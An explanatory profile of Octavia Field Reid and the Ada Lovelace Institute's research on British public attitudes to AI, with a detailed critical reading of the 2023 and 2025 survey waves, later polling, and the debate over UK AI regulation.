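# Octavia Field Reid on public attitudes to AI and public participation in governance

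## Who Octavia Field Reid is and what she works on

Octavia Field Reid studies what the public thinks about artificial intelligence and how people can take part in governing it. She is an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that works on data and AI. Her two main positions are that the public wants binding and independent regulation of AI, and that people whose lives AI affects should have a real say in decisions about it. A good survey can test the first fairly directly. The second is about how decisions should be made. A survey can show that people would like a say, but determining whether they should get one, and whether decisions improve when they do, takes other kinds of evidence and some argument.

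Her full title is Associate Director (Public Participation & Research Practice), and colleagues on a joint project listed her under it in March 2025. According to the December 2024 version of her Ada Lovelace Institute profile, she leads two teams. Public Participation Research gathers the views and experiences of people affected by data and AI, and tries to get those views into policy and industry decisions. Research Practice has a wider remit, connecting the design of the institute's studies to its strategy, its publications and the evaluation of its work. Field Reid therefore has some influence on how the institute does research, including research she does not write.

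She has an MA in digital media culture and an MSc in social research. In December 2024 she was a doctoral candidate in science and technology studies at University College London (UCL), specialising in technology governance and corporate law. At the time she also sat on the public engagement advisory board of Smart Data Research UK and belonged to the College of Experts of the Digital Good Network, a research network based at the University of Sheffield. In February 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) announced that she would chair a panel on participatory AI governance at a symposium in Paris, just before the international AI Action Summit there.

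Her earlier work appears under the name Octavia Reeve, including the 2023 survey that made this line of research widely known. The 2025 follow-up credits her as Octavia Field Reid. Both names appear in the acknowledgements of *How do people feel about AI?*, a presentation by her colleague Roshni Modhvadia that covers the two surveys. Responsible AI UK's *Meet the Team*, which lists the members of a working group on public participation in AI research, also has her as Octavia Reeve, with an older job title, Associate Director (Impact & research practice).

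### The Ada Lovelace Institute

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on social policy, set up the institute in 2018 and named it after the nineteenth-century mathematician. It committed £5 million over five years and asked the institute to bring together people with different views on the ethics of data and AI, build evidence on how these technologies affect society and groups within it, and promote practices that deserve public trust. The institute's founding partners included the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science), the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Wellcome Trust and techUK, the trade association for British technology companies.

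Nuffield remains the Ada Lovelace Institute's main backer. In *Our funders*, the institute also thanks the Arts and Humanities Research Council (a public funder), the philanthropic organisation Luminate and the Health Foundation. The institute describes itself as independent of government, universities and the private sector. That claim is about who sets its agenda, so it is compatible with taking some public money and having had an industry body among its founding partners.

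The Ada Lovelace Institute is independent of government and industry, but it does take positions. Its founding announcement described it as "speaking on behalf of the public interest and society". In its mission statement, *About*, it undertakes to represent people in debates where companies and governments have more power than they do. Its *Strategy 2025–28* (2025) lists slow government regulation among the main obstacles to AI that works for society, and says the institute wants to judge its work partly by changes in policy and law. The strategy also claims that the institute influenced the EU's AI Act and British decisions on contact tracing and vaccine passports during the pandemic.

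The Ada Lovelace Institute measures whether the public wants AI regulated and also presses for regulation. On the web page for Field Reid's research area, *Public Participation & Research*, it openly reports that a 2023 review of public attitudes "helped to strengthen Ada's case for regulation".

There is reason to ask whether this double role affects the findings, and it comes from a project Field Reid worked on. In *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions*, Susan Oman described a review of 320 pieces of evidence on public views of AI that she carried out with Sara Cannizzaro. They found that researchers who are positive about AI tend to find that the public is positive too, while critics of AI tend to find that the public is worried. Oman concluded that researchers' motives and methods affect what they find. Some of the association could run the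 other way, since researchers who keep meeting worried people may well become critics. Even so, the pattern that the institute's own partners found across the field probably applies to the institute too.

The surveys have some safeguards. The institute wrote both with the Alan Turing Institute, methodologists at the London School of Economics contributed to the first, and the raw data and codebooks are public, so outsiders can check the calculations. Open data protects well against miscounting and selective tables, but less well against problems with the choice of questions and the wording of the answer options, which the researchers settled before anyone replied.

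### Main publications and her part in them

Almost all of this work has several authors, and Field Reid's role ranges from co-author to no recorded part. Her profile features work on participatory data stewardship, which means involving people in decisions about how organisations keep and use their data, and *Critical analytics?*, a study of what local authorities learned when they first used data analytics to run services. The profile also features a celebration of six women computer scientists for Ada Lovelace Day in 2020, so being listed there is weak evidence of authorship. It is safer to describe the listed items as institute work with which she has a connection.

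Her authorship is clear from June 2023, when the two institutes published the first *How do people feel about AI?* survey (wave one), which covered more than 4,000 adults in Britain. The press release, Ada Lovelace Institute's *Majority of British public support ‘laws and regulations’* (2023), lists eight co-authors, three from the Turing and five, including Octavia Reeve, from the Ada Lovelace Institute. It quotes only two of the others, Andrew Strait and Helen Margetts. *What do the public think about AI?*, a rapid review of existing studies that she co-authored, came out in October 2023, before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023), a discussion paper on public participation, followed in December and drew on that review.

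The second survey, wave two, appeared in March 2025 with fewer authors: Modhvadia and Field Reid from the Ada Lovelace Institute, and Margetts and Tvesha Sippy from the Turing. Two later publications look like part of the same series. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Making good* (2025), a June report on what communities understand by AI for the public good, came out of a project to which Field Reid's institute contributed, but that alone does not make her an author. She did not co-author the July 2025 chapter on AI in the long-running British Social Attitudes series, in which Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) examined how political orientation shapes views of AI.

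The institute was also interested in public participation before Octavia Field Reid led its work in that area. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's profile of Reema Patel, she was a member of the founding team and led its early research on public attitudes and deliberation. Patel and Field Reid later worked together on the programme that produced wave two.

### Public Voices in AI

That programme was Public Voices in AI, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025. Field Reid was a co-investigator, one of the researchers who shared responsibility for the grant with its leader. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding body, contributed £850,000, according to the University of Sheffield's *New UKRI project aims to ensure that public voices are front and centre*, published at the launch. Helen Kennedy, a professor of digital society, led the programme from the Digital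 Good Network at Sheffield. The other partners were the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, UCL and Elgon Social Research, which Patel directs.

Its starting point was that AI systems used in welfare, policing and border control burden some groups more than others, and that those groups have the least power over how the systems are built or used. The team set out to put these groups first, and reserved up to £195,000 for participatory projects with people whom AI harms or whom AI research tends to leave out. Applicants had three weeks, from 31 May to 20 June 2024, a short time for a small community organisation.

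The Ada Lovelace Institute was responsible for the programme's new national survey and its community-level research. The institute's *Public voices in AI* describes the community research, in which local people in Belfast, Southampton and the London borough of Lambeth worked as researchers alongside the institute's staff.

In another strand, an evidence review, Oman and Cannizzaro found little research that properly included diverse populations and a good deal of what Oman calls "inclusion washing", where researchers approach a particular group to give an impression of acceptance. Her example is a finding that black women support the use of AI in diagnosing breast cancer. The researchers had spoken only to black women, and had worded the questions in a way that made the claim easy to produce. Oman worries that a health service could invest in such a tool believing that it served these patients,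 when they had never really endorsed it.

A panel of six members of the public from across the UK also advised the programme. It was run by Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a voice in the use of data. Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* lists the panel's activities. In July 2024 the panel discussed which uses of AI the survey should cover. In August it considered which communities the proposed projects would miss. In November it commented on early ideas from officials planning a "Digital Centre of Government", and in March 2025 some members helped to present the findings in Parliament and in Sheffield. At its *AI Funders Conference* (2026), Connected by Data credited the panel with shaping the survey, the grant decisions and the presentation of results.

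That account comes from the body that ran the panel, but it is plausible because the July meeting took place before the survey began. The panel also had limits. All six members had taken part in public engagement on AI before, which makes them unusual, and they advised the researchers, who made the final decisions.

Responsible AI UK's *Public Voices in AI* describes the programme's main practical product, a framework that sorts ways of involving people in AI by how much power they give the public, from low to high. The framework is meant for use at different stages of a system's development. Consultation, which means asking people for their views while leaving the whole decision to someone else, belongs towards the low end. The team also produced a repository of recent projects that had involved the public, slides for introducing AI in public discussions, a film, and a webtoon (a comic for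 reading on a screen) of the evidence review.

### Four ways to find out what people think

Field Reid's work uses several research methods to answer different questions. Police use of facial recognition, which the institute has studied extensively, is a convenient example for each method.

Survey researchers ask many people the same questions and count the answers, for example to find out what share of UK adults are concerned about police use of facial recognition. The accuracy of the results depends on how those people are selected. People who volunteer for online polls may differ from those who do not, so for wave two the researchers used a random probability panel, a standing group of participants whom the survey organisation had recruited by random selection. *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes that survey, which the social research organisation NatCen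 carried out for the two institutes. Surveys are bad at distinguishing settled opinions from ones that respondents form on the spot. This is a real risk with AI, because respondents may not have heard of the use they are asked about. In wave one, only 19% of people knew that AI is used in assessing eligibility for welfare benefits.

A focus group is a guided conversation, usually among six to ten people. It suits questions such as "What do people mean when they call these cameras intrusive?" One participant may be thinking of mistaken arrests and another of being watched on the way to a protest, a difference that would be lost if both just ticked a box marked "concerned". Focus groups can't show what percentage of the public holds a view, because they are too small and participants influence each other as they talk.

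Public deliberation adds time and information. A diverse group learns about an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations. A citizens' jury is a small version whose members, usually chosen at random, hear evidence and give a reasoned verdict. The matching question would be "Under what conditions, if any, should the police use facial recognition?" The institute did something close to this in 2020 with its Citizens' Biometrics Council, in which 50 members of the public considered what is or isn't acceptable in the use of biometrics (technologies that identify people from their faces, fingerprints or other bodily features) and made 30 recommendations. DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue*, on AI that learns from sensitive data, was smaller. In autumn 2025, 22 people in one district of Birmingham attended three workshops, with presentations and group exercises before they gave informed views.

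People in a deliberation finish it knowing more about the subject than the public they came from. Their conclusions are evidence of what a group like them would think after learning about the subject, which can be quite different from what most people think now. The organisers also choose the speakers and the reading, and an unbalanced choice can bias the result.

In co-designed research, participants help decide what the study is about. The work in Belfast, Southampton and Lambeth was co-designed, and it began with what people there thought a good community looked like before turning to the place of AI in it. A similar project on policing might address the question "What would make this neighbourhood feel safe to the people who live here, and do cameras come into it at all?" Researchers who had set out to study facial recognition would probably never have put it that way. But because each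 place ends up with a somewhat different study, it is hard to combine the results or to say how many people elsewhere would agree.

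## What the 2023 and 2025 surveys found

According to Modhvadia, pollsters before 2022 mostly asked about AI in general, or about a single application such as self-driving cars, and had people place it somewhere between helpful and harmful. *How do people feel about AI?*, the first of these surveys, asked about a range of specific uses. For each use, it asked separately how beneficial people thought it would be and how concerned they were about it.

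A single question about "AI" would hide large differences between uses. In wave two, 86% of people thought AI for assessing cancer risk would be beneficial, but only 36% thought so of mental health chatbots, so the answer to a general question depends on which use comes to mind. Most people also have no definition of AI to guide their answer. In a 2022 government survey cited by Modhvadia and the rest of the wave-one team, only 13% said they could give a full explanation of AI. A single scale from helpful to harmful would also hide mixed views. Someone who thinks facial recognition will catch criminals but dreads a false match will probably pick the midpoint, and so will someone who has never thought about it.

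"Facial recognition for policing and surveillance" was a single item in both waves, but it could be split into separate uses. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found that people were most comfortable with facial recognition when it had a specific purpose, such as finding missing people (78%).

### The two samples

| | Wave one | Wave two |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | November to December 2022 | 25 October to 24 November 2024 |
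| Territory | Great Britain | United Kingdom |
| Panel | Kantar Public Voice | NatCen Opinion Panel |
| Respondents | 4,010 | 3,513 |
| Uses of AI | 17, with nine put to each person | 8, all put to everyone |
| Asian respondents | 261 | 433 |
| Black respondents | 90 | 198 |

Both panels use random probability sampling, and in both waves the researchers interviewed a couple of hundred people by telephone because they were offline or preferred it. The 17 uses in wave one ranged from unlocking a phone to autonomous weapons. Asking everyone about all of them would have taken too long, so the researchers asked each person about roughly half. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after fieldwork for wave one began, so that wave records opinion from just before chatbots became an everyday topic.

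Wave one included too few people from minority ethnic groups for the team to publish separate results for them. For wave two, the researchers therefore surveyed extra people from three groups so that they could analyse each group's answers separately: people of Black or Asian ethnicity, people with few digital skills, and people with a household income of £1,500 a month or less, adjusted for household size. They then weighted the national figures so that each group counted according to its true share of the population. The team also stopped splitting the questionnaire and asked every respondent about every use of AI, which meant a shorter list. Six uses carried over, language models and mental health chatbots were added, and eleven uses were dropped, including targeted advertising, the screening of job applications, and autonomous weapons, which had concerned 71% of people in wave one.

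Of the 5,650 panel members invited to wave two, 62% took part. That is a good rate, but it makes the survey look slightly more representative than it was. NatCen recruits its panel from people who have already taken part in studies such as British Social Attitudes, so anyone who refuses those studies could not have been invited. Modhvadia and the wave-two team also think they probably reached too few people with low digital skills, because the panel held only basic information about who uses the internet.

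### How the net benefit score works

The researchers summarise opinion on each use with a net benefit score. They subtract each respondent's concern rating from their benefit rating, then average the results across respondents. In the wave-one appendix, "very beneficial" is coded as 3, "fairly beneficial" as 2, "not very" as 1 and "not at all" as 0, and the answers on concern are coded the same way.

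A respondent's score for each technology is how beneficial she thinks it would be minus how concerned she is about it, on a range from −3 to +3. If she thinks AI for reading cancer scans would be very beneficial and is not very concerned about it, her score is 3 − 1 = 2. If she thinks driverless cars would be not very beneficial and is very concerned about them, her score is 1 − 3 = −2. Anyone who answers "don't know" to either question is left out of the average. The appendix gives the formula as concern minus benefit, which would turn her 2 for cancer scans into −2. This must be a slip, because the next sentence and the main text both describe positive scores as favourable.

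The score loses some of the information from the two questions. A person who answers "very" to both gets zero, as does someone who answers "not at all" to both, so the percentages are worth reading alongside the averages. The score also leaves out people without an opinion, who are more common for some uses than for others. *Artificial intelligence*, the British Social Attitudes chapter on the wave-two data by Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), could include 2,839 respondents in its statistical model for police facial recognition but only 2,310 in the one for language models.

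### What people thought of each use

Cancer detection had the highest score in both waves, 1.58 in 2022 and 1.34 in 2024. Police facial recognition also scored high, at 1.23 and then 1.17. In the second wave, 91% thought facial recognition was beneficial, slightly more than for cancer detection, and 39% were concerned about it. Yet when respondents chose from a list of specific worries, 64% picked doctors relying too heavily on the cancer technology, and 54% picked false accusations from facial recognition.

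Driverless cars were unpopular in both waves. In the second wave, 75% of respondents were concerned about them and 45% thought they were beneficial, although 63% agreed they would make travel easier for disabled people and others who have difficulty driving.

General-purpose language models such as ChatGPT scored 0.38 and mental health chatbots −0.56. Modhvadia and the wave-two team are cautious about this comparison, since respondents may not have realised how closely the two technologies are related. Only 7% had used a mental health chatbot, against 40% for language models. The most common worry about mental health chatbots was the loss of human contact, chosen by 68%. Robotic care assistants fell from a positive score in wave one to −0.07, and 82% worried about people missing out on human interaction. People seem to accept AI that finds a tumour or a suspect much more readily than AI that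 replaces a carer or therapist.

The welfare result is the hardest to interpret. In wave two, 59% were concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit, and 47% thought it beneficial. But only 18% had heard of it, about the same as the 19% in wave one, so most respondents were reacting to a short description they had just read. According to the wave-one description, a claim often goes no further unless the software has first passed it, which would put many people off. A more reassuring description might have produced a more favourable result. I would still take the concern seriously, because claimants who learn that a computer has assessed their case will often be hearing about the system for the first time too.

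### Who is more worried

Police facial recognition concerned 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents, compared with 39% of the public overall. More than 60% of each group specifically worried about false accusations. They have reason to worry, since researchers have found facial recognition less accurate for darker-skinned women than for white men. However, about 80% of each group thought language models were beneficial, compared with 63% of the public overall.

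The team wanted at least 380 respondents from each minority ethnic group. It invited all 353 Black members of the panel but got only 198 Black respondents. With a group that small, the sampling error on the 57% is about seven points either way, and somewhat more after weighting. The gap with the general public is too large to be due to sampling error, but the sample is too small to support finer comparisons, such as the one between Black and Asian respondents.

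Low income has the most consistent effect. Sippy and colleagues compared people on either side of the £1,500 line while holding ethnicity, age, education, digital skills and political views constant. The poorer group had lower net benefit scores for all eight uses. The differences were modest, between 0.15 and 0.35 points on a scale from −3 to +3, and the largest was for welfare. People on low incomes were less concerned than average about language models (42% against 47%), so the usual summary that they are more concerned about every use is too broad. Their score for language models is lower because they see less benefit in them. The researchers suggest that income matters because of worries about access and unfair decisions, but the survey had no question that would test this.

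Graduates are often more sceptical about AI than other people, which counts against the view that concern comes from ignorance. In wave one, graduates gave most uses lower scores than non-graduates did, although several of the differences were not statistically significant. In wave two, they again gave lower scores to most uses, but not to driverless cars or robotic care assistants. Political views may explain some of this. Once Sippy and colleagues controlled for them, graduates were significantly more negative only about police facial recognition, and they were more positive about driverless cars and care robots.

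In wave two, people who had heard of a use of AI gave it a higher score in six cases out of eight, and people with better digital skills also tended to be more positive. Familiarity may reassure people, but it is equally possible that enthusiasts read more about technology. In wave one, people who knew about targeted advertising liked it less. Overall, ignorance looks like a poor general explanation of concern, and a campaign to inform the public could just as easily raise concern about some uses.

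Attitudes to AI differ most by politics when the state uses it. Welfare assessment scored −0.6 among the most left-wing third of respondents and 0.2 among the most right-wing third. Police facial recognition scored 0.7 among the most libertarian third and 1.6 among the most authoritarian. Left-wing and right-wing respondents both gave driverless cars −0.7. Even so, politics and demographics together account for only 16% of the variation in scores for facial recognition and about 1% for mental health chatbots, so most disagreement about AI is between people with similar politics and demographics.

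### Did concern rise between the waves?

Modhvadia and the wave-two team reported that views of AI's benefits had stayed roughly stable since 2022 while concern had increased, most sharply on welfare, from 44% to 59%. They added that such comparisons are "indicative of trends, and not conclusive evidence". This caution is justified because the second survey used a different panel, added Northern Ireland, and questioned different people, so the results cannot show how individuals' views changed. Respondents also considered each use of AI alongside a different set of other uses.

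The wave-two report says concern rose for all six repeated uses, but NatCen's summary says it rose for all except driverless cars. Concern about driverless cars went from 72% to 75%, which is close to what sampling error could produce. On welfare, the wave-two report's summary says benefits had outweighed concerns in wave one, but the report later says the wave-one score was negative. The wave-one report gave a score of 0.04, and its researchers described benefit and concern as evenly balanced. So opinion on welfare moved from neutral to negative.

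Awareness offers a rough check on how comparable the waves are. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people who had heard of AI for assessing loan repayment fell from 35% to 24%, and the share who had heard of robotic care assistants fell from 32% to 24%. People probably didn't forget about these uses during two years of constant news about AI. More likely, the second survey reached more people who pay little attention to technology, or something about the questionnaire changed the answers. Either way, a gap of around ten points between the waves can appear without any real change in opinion.

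A similar doubt applies to the lists of specific worries and advantages, because respondents in wave two seem to have ticked more boxes of both kinds. The share worried about facial recognition gathering and sharing personal information rose from 38% to 56%, but the share who expected it to be more accurate than police officers also rose, from 55% to 66%. More people also ticked speed as an advantage of AI in welfare.

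The 15-point rise on welfare is larger than these oddities and probably reflects some real change, but the smaller increases could easily come from the change of survey. Polling by the ONS, Britain's national statistics office, shows no general rise in the part of this period it covers. In November 2023, 26% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, compared with 25% in August 2024. The polling began a year after wave one, so it would have missed any jump in the months after ChatGPT appeared.

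### British attitudes in 2026

Attitudes have clearly worsened since then. In June 2026 the ONS found that 38% of adults in Great Britain saw more risks than benefits in AI, 13% saw more benefits, and 43% thought the two were equal. A small part of this change may come from the wording. Unlike the August 2024 definition of AI, the one respondents saw in 2026 mentioned self-driving vehicles, which would remind them of a use people particularly dislike. But the share who disagreed that AI would benefit them has risen from 20% to 27% since August 2025, with no change in the definition. It was 14% in November 2023.

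The share who expect to benefit has barely changed, from 38% in 2023 to 36% in 2026. Pessimism has grown mainly as fewer people give a neutral answer. The wave-two team described the same pattern of stable hopes and growing worries, although on the ONS's question about risks and benefits, worries grew only after August 2024.

Other polls from 2026 had broadly similar results. RAi UK and King's College London's Digital Future Institute commissioned a survey of 2,055 UK adults in June. It found that people were becoming more cautious but still recognised potential benefits. On driverless cars, Opinium found that 33% of adults saw no benefits and 52% could name at least one.

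Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, reported a more positive result from December 2025. Of 2,002 adults, 77% were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% were both. However, the respondents came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research. Among them, 59% had a degree and 93% had used a language model, compared with 58% of the public in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. The overlap between enthusiasm and worry is believable and fits what both waves found, but the 77% is probably too high for the country as a whole.

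The ONS also asked in June 2026 which tasks people would trust AI to carry out. Customer service was the task chosen most often, at 27%, while 32% would not trust AI with any task. Only 5% would trust it with caregiving and 4% with decision-making in government.

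## What she says the public wants from AI regulation

Field Reid thinks the British public wants binding rules on AI and that the government has failed to provide them. She said this most directly in the Ada Lovelace Institute's March 2025 press release for wave two, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort with AI* (2025), where she described the government's failure to legislate as "in direct contrast to public concerns and a growing desire for regulation". She warned that this could provoke a backlash, particularly from minority groups and the people AI harms most, which would hold back adoption. In her view, a lack of public trust will be the greatest barrier to realising AI's potential.

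The argument should appeal even to a government that cares mainly about growth. Such a government needs people to use AI, and people are slow to use things they don't trust. If laws would make people more comfortable with AI, passing them would help the economy as well as protect the public. The argument holds only if people want new laws enough to accept the drawbacks, and if the lack of laws is part of what puts them off AI. Researchers have collected far more evidence about what people want than about what puts them off.

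### Laws, appeals and the power to stop a product

Respondents in both waves could choose any number of answers when asked what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with AI. Laws and regulations were the most common choice both times, at 62% in wave one and 72% in wave two. A clear procedure for appealing to a human against an AI decision came second, at 59% and then 65%. In wave two, 61% chose information about how an AI system had reached a decision about them.

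In full, the top answer was laws and regulations that ban some uses of technology and "guide the use of all AI technologies". It doesn't mention new laws, so someone who would be reassured to learn that data protection law already covers AI could tick it too. But the technology news site UKTN reported in *British public demands AI laws despite government’s hands off approach, survey finds* that 72% would be more comfortable if new laws were in place, and NatCen wrote in its summary that 72% "support laws regulating AI use". Most of the 72% probably do support such laws, but the survey asked what would make them more comfortable, and someone could be more comfortable with a law in place and still oppose it.

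There is also stronger evidence that a large majority found the idea of laws reassuring in both waves than that the desire for them grew by ten points. Respondents in wave two seem to have ticked more boxes in general, and the share choosing the appeals answer rose by six points. The list of measures also grew from seven to eight.

In wave two, Modhvadia and the team also asked how important it was for the government or independent regulators, and not just private companies, to have four powers over AI: stopping harmful products, monitoring risks, setting safety standards, and getting safety information from developers. Of those surveyed, 88% said the power to stop a product that poses a risk of serious harm was important. Few people would probably say otherwise, so this mostly shows that few object in principle. However, the team chose the four powers because British regulators largely lacked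 them. Outside narrow areas such as medical devices, no regulator could restrict the sale of an AI product, and no law required anyone to test the large general-purpose models for safety.

There is some evidence that people want the overseer to be independent of both business and government. In wave one, 66% were concerned about private companies producing AI to assess welfare claims, compared with 51% if another government body produced it and 42% if universities did.

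### Data sharing and online harms

In wave two, 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing data about them with private companies to train AI, and only 3% had no opinion. That question did not mention any benefit from sharing, but one in *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), a survey report from the research group Diffusion, did. It asked people to choose between letting trusted researchers and firms use anonymised NHS data in developing treatments and keeping private companies away from the data altogether. Opponents of sharing led by only seven percentage points. People may also trust the NHS more than other public bodies, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, many people who are concerned about data sharing would probably accept it for a good enough purpose.

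The press release for wave two says that 67% of the public had encountered some form of AI-related harm at least a few times. The survey asked about online harms that *may* have been AI-generated: false information (61% had encountered it), financial fraud (58%), deepfakes, which are fake images or videos of real people (58%), and content promoting violence, abuse or hate (39%). For each harm, at least 20% were unsure whether AI was involved. Many of the others must have been guessing too, because a scam email doesn't show whether AI wrote it. The 67% is therefore the share of people who think they have seen harmful material online at least a few times, and the share who have seen such material made by AI could be a good deal smaller.

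People aged 18 to 24 reported the most exposure, with 85% saying they had encountered deepfakes. But only 73 people of that age took part, so the sampling error is about eight points either way, before allowing for weighting.

Worry about such material is nearly universal, at 94%. This result supports a general AI law less strongly than the others do, because fraud is already a crime and a scam does the same damage whether or not AI wrote it. Better enforcement of existing law might satisfy many of these people.

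### Explanations and accuracy

Wave two found that 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. Both waves also tested how much people value explainability, which is how far the reasons for an AI system's decision can be given to the person affected. Respondents first read that AI systems often aim to be faster and more accurate than a human, but that it may not always be possible to explain their decisions. They then considered four statements:

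- The most accurate decision matters more than an explanation.
- An explanation is sometimes necessary, even if it makes the decision less accurate.
- An explanation is always necessary, even if it makes all decisions less accurate.
- Humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them.

In wave one, 10% put accuracy first, 26% wanted an explanation sometimes, 22% always wanted one, and 31% wanted humans to decide. In wave two, 8% put accuracy first and 37% wanted humans to decide. According to the wave-two report, 62% think an explanation should always accompany a decision. This figure probably combines people who always want an explanation with those who want humans to decide. If so, the comparable wave-one figure is 53%. NatCen's summary of wave two gives 31% for human decision-makers, which looks like the wave-one figure carried over by mistake.

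Modhvadia and both survey teams conclude that the public values explanations above accuracy. Support for putting accuracy first is very low. But the most popular statement in wave one was about who makes the decision, and a person could choose it because she thinks humans are more accurate. The question also asked about AI decisions in general, which these surveys were designed to avoid. A patient waiting for the result of a cancer scan might well accept a more accurate answer without an explanation, but still insist on an explanation if a computer stopped her benefits.

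### Who should be responsible

The share choosing an independent regulator as the body most responsible for AI safety went from 41% in wave one to 58% in wave two, but the two figures are probably not comparable. Modhvadia and the wave-one team let people choose up to two bodies from a list of seven, so the shares could total at most 200%. In wave two, the regulator and the companies developing AI each got 58%. Judging by the results for England, an oversight committee with citizen involvement got about 30% and international standards bodies about 35%. Those four add up to roughly 180%, so a limit of two would leave only about 20% for the other three bodies combined. In wave one, every body got at least 16%. Wave two almost certainly let people choose more than two, which would have raised the regulator's figure even if opinions had not changed.

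The wave-two summary says that 58% of people believe "both" the regulator and the companies should be responsible. This misreads two separate results of 58% each. The share who hold both views could be as low as 16%.

In wave one, 43% of 18–24-year-olds chose the companies, compared with 17% of people over 55. NatCen describes the same pattern in wave two as younger adults leaning towards "company-led oversight". That reads too much into the answers, because people can hold a company responsible for the safety of its product without trusting it to supervise itself. The wave-one team thought young people might be demanding more from developers because they had encountered more harm online.

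### Would people accept the costs?

According to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion research, people's answers about AI regulation depend heavily on how researchers frame the question. People may answer differently once a question mentions the possible downsides of regulation.

The Ada Lovelace Institute published a survey of 1,928 UK adults in December 2025. Field Reid's colleague Imogen Parker sets out the results in *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025). Independent regulation was important to 89% of respondents. The same share agreed that AI products should not be rolled out until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". Almost three-quarters agreed that ethical or social objections can justify restricting or banning a use of AI that would help the economy.

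The survey asked people to agree or disagree with statements, and people tend to agree with survey statements. That can't fully explain the results, because only 38% thought it important for Britain to keep pace with other countries if that meant "lighter rules", so respondents were distinguishing between the statements. But the trade-offs were vague. "Slows things down" could mean a chatbot that arrives a month late or a cancer test that arrives five years late.

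YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults for Diffusion in December 2025. Asked to choose between two positions, 78% preferred giving the government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, and 10% preferred trusting leading companies to manage safety voluntarily. In another such choice, 85% wanted strong laws to force companies to make AI safe, and 10% would trust companies to innovate responsibly. Diffusion's report also advises politicians and campaigners on how to win support for regulation, which may have influenced the wording of the questions, but even fairly slanted wording would not account for majorities this large.

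This is better evidence than the comfort question, and it counters the objection that people merely like the sound of rules. It doesn't settle the dispute with the government, whose policy for most uses of AI is to rely on existing regulators, because respondents weren't offered that option. The choice was closer to real policy for the most powerful models, since the government has made non-binding agreements with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the public's preference there is clear.

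Stone also presents the 62%, the 72%, the institute's 89% and his own 85% as a rising trend, but they can't show one because they come from different questions. The first two measure comfort, the 89% measures agreement that safety should come before speed, and the 85% comes from a choice between laws and trusting companies.

Falling behind other countries seems to be the downside of strict regulation that divides people most. In a poll published by Public First, people disagreed over whether to focus on responsible development, even if countries like China took the lead, or to stay at the frontier. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, concluded in ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024) that the public supports both aims to a similar degree. The institute's finding of 38% support for lighter rules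 suggests otherwise, but it did not ask people to give anything up in return for strict ones.

The wave-one team cites an older poll that comes closest to asking directly about a specific policy. In March 2023, 62% of 2,000 adults supported a new government agency to regulate AI models, similar to the one that regulates medicines. It would be useful to ask this again, but include the government's preferred alternative and a concrete trade-off, such as new AI products reaching Britain six months later.

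### Agreement between left and right

Opinion on regulation is much less partisan than opinion on police facial recognition or AI in welfare. Sippy and colleagues found that laws and regulations would make 76% of people with left-wing views and 70% of those with right-wing views more comfortable with AI. The figures were 77% for libertarians and 67% for authoritarians. Assurance from a government regulator was less popular, at 58% on the left and 55% on the right.

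Three of the four political differences remained statistically significant after controls for demographics and digital skills, but they were small. Income and digital skills were more closely related to the answers than politics was. In the United States, by contrast, researchers have found that conservatives tend to see AI as risky but oppose regulating it.

A British government that passed an AI law would therefore be unlikely to face opposition on principle from half the country. However, the chapter uses the comfort question, so it shares that question's weakness. Left and right would probably disagree about costs, because people on the right generally worry more about burdens on business. In Diffusion's survey, Conservative voters split almost evenly between choosing to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" and choosing to support business and engineers to drive growth, while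 90% of Green voters chose the first option.

### The government's case for waiting

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that year repeated the commitment in softer terms, but no bill followed. In January 2025 the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan called the existing approach to regulation "a source of strength". Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it" and would give business the political stability it needs.

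AI is changing quickly, so a detailed law could be out of date by the time it came into force. A medicines regulator already knows how to judge whether a diagnostic tool is dangerous, and is better placed to do so than a new body covering everything from hospitals to car insurance. Ministers also hope that a lighter approach will attract AI companies and investment, and industry complaints about the EU's AI Act have made them more wary of a general law. A government might accept every survey result in this field and still conclude that growth and better-funded regulators would serve the public better than a bill.

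Parker replies that waiting prevents the testing that Starmer said should come first. Hospitals and councils that buy AI can't see inside the models, so they are poorly placed to find faults, and without a law the risk passes from the developer to the staff who use the product. This is a strong argument against relying on existing regulators alone, because a regulator of medical devices can reject a particular product but has little power over the company that built the general-purpose model it uses. The argument doesn't depend on public opinion, and it would support a narrow law on model developers better than a general AI bill.

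The public also seems to weigh growth differently. Participants in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Making good* research, published in June 2025, recognised that AI matters to the economy but saw growth as only one part of the public good. They doubted that a programme would do much good if it started from AI and then looked for social problems to solve.

### Building trust through outreach

The Tony Blair Institute, the think tank founded by the former prime minister, agrees with Field Reid that distrust could hold back AI but puts much more weight on persuasion. *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* (Margetts and Mökander, 2025) summarises the institute's two-part strategy, which *What the UK Thinks About AI* sets out in full. The institute says the government should make AI worthy of trust through safety testing and proportionate regulation. It also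 recommends a national outreach programme of training, public lectures and visits to AI laboratories, so that people can see how AI might help in daily life.

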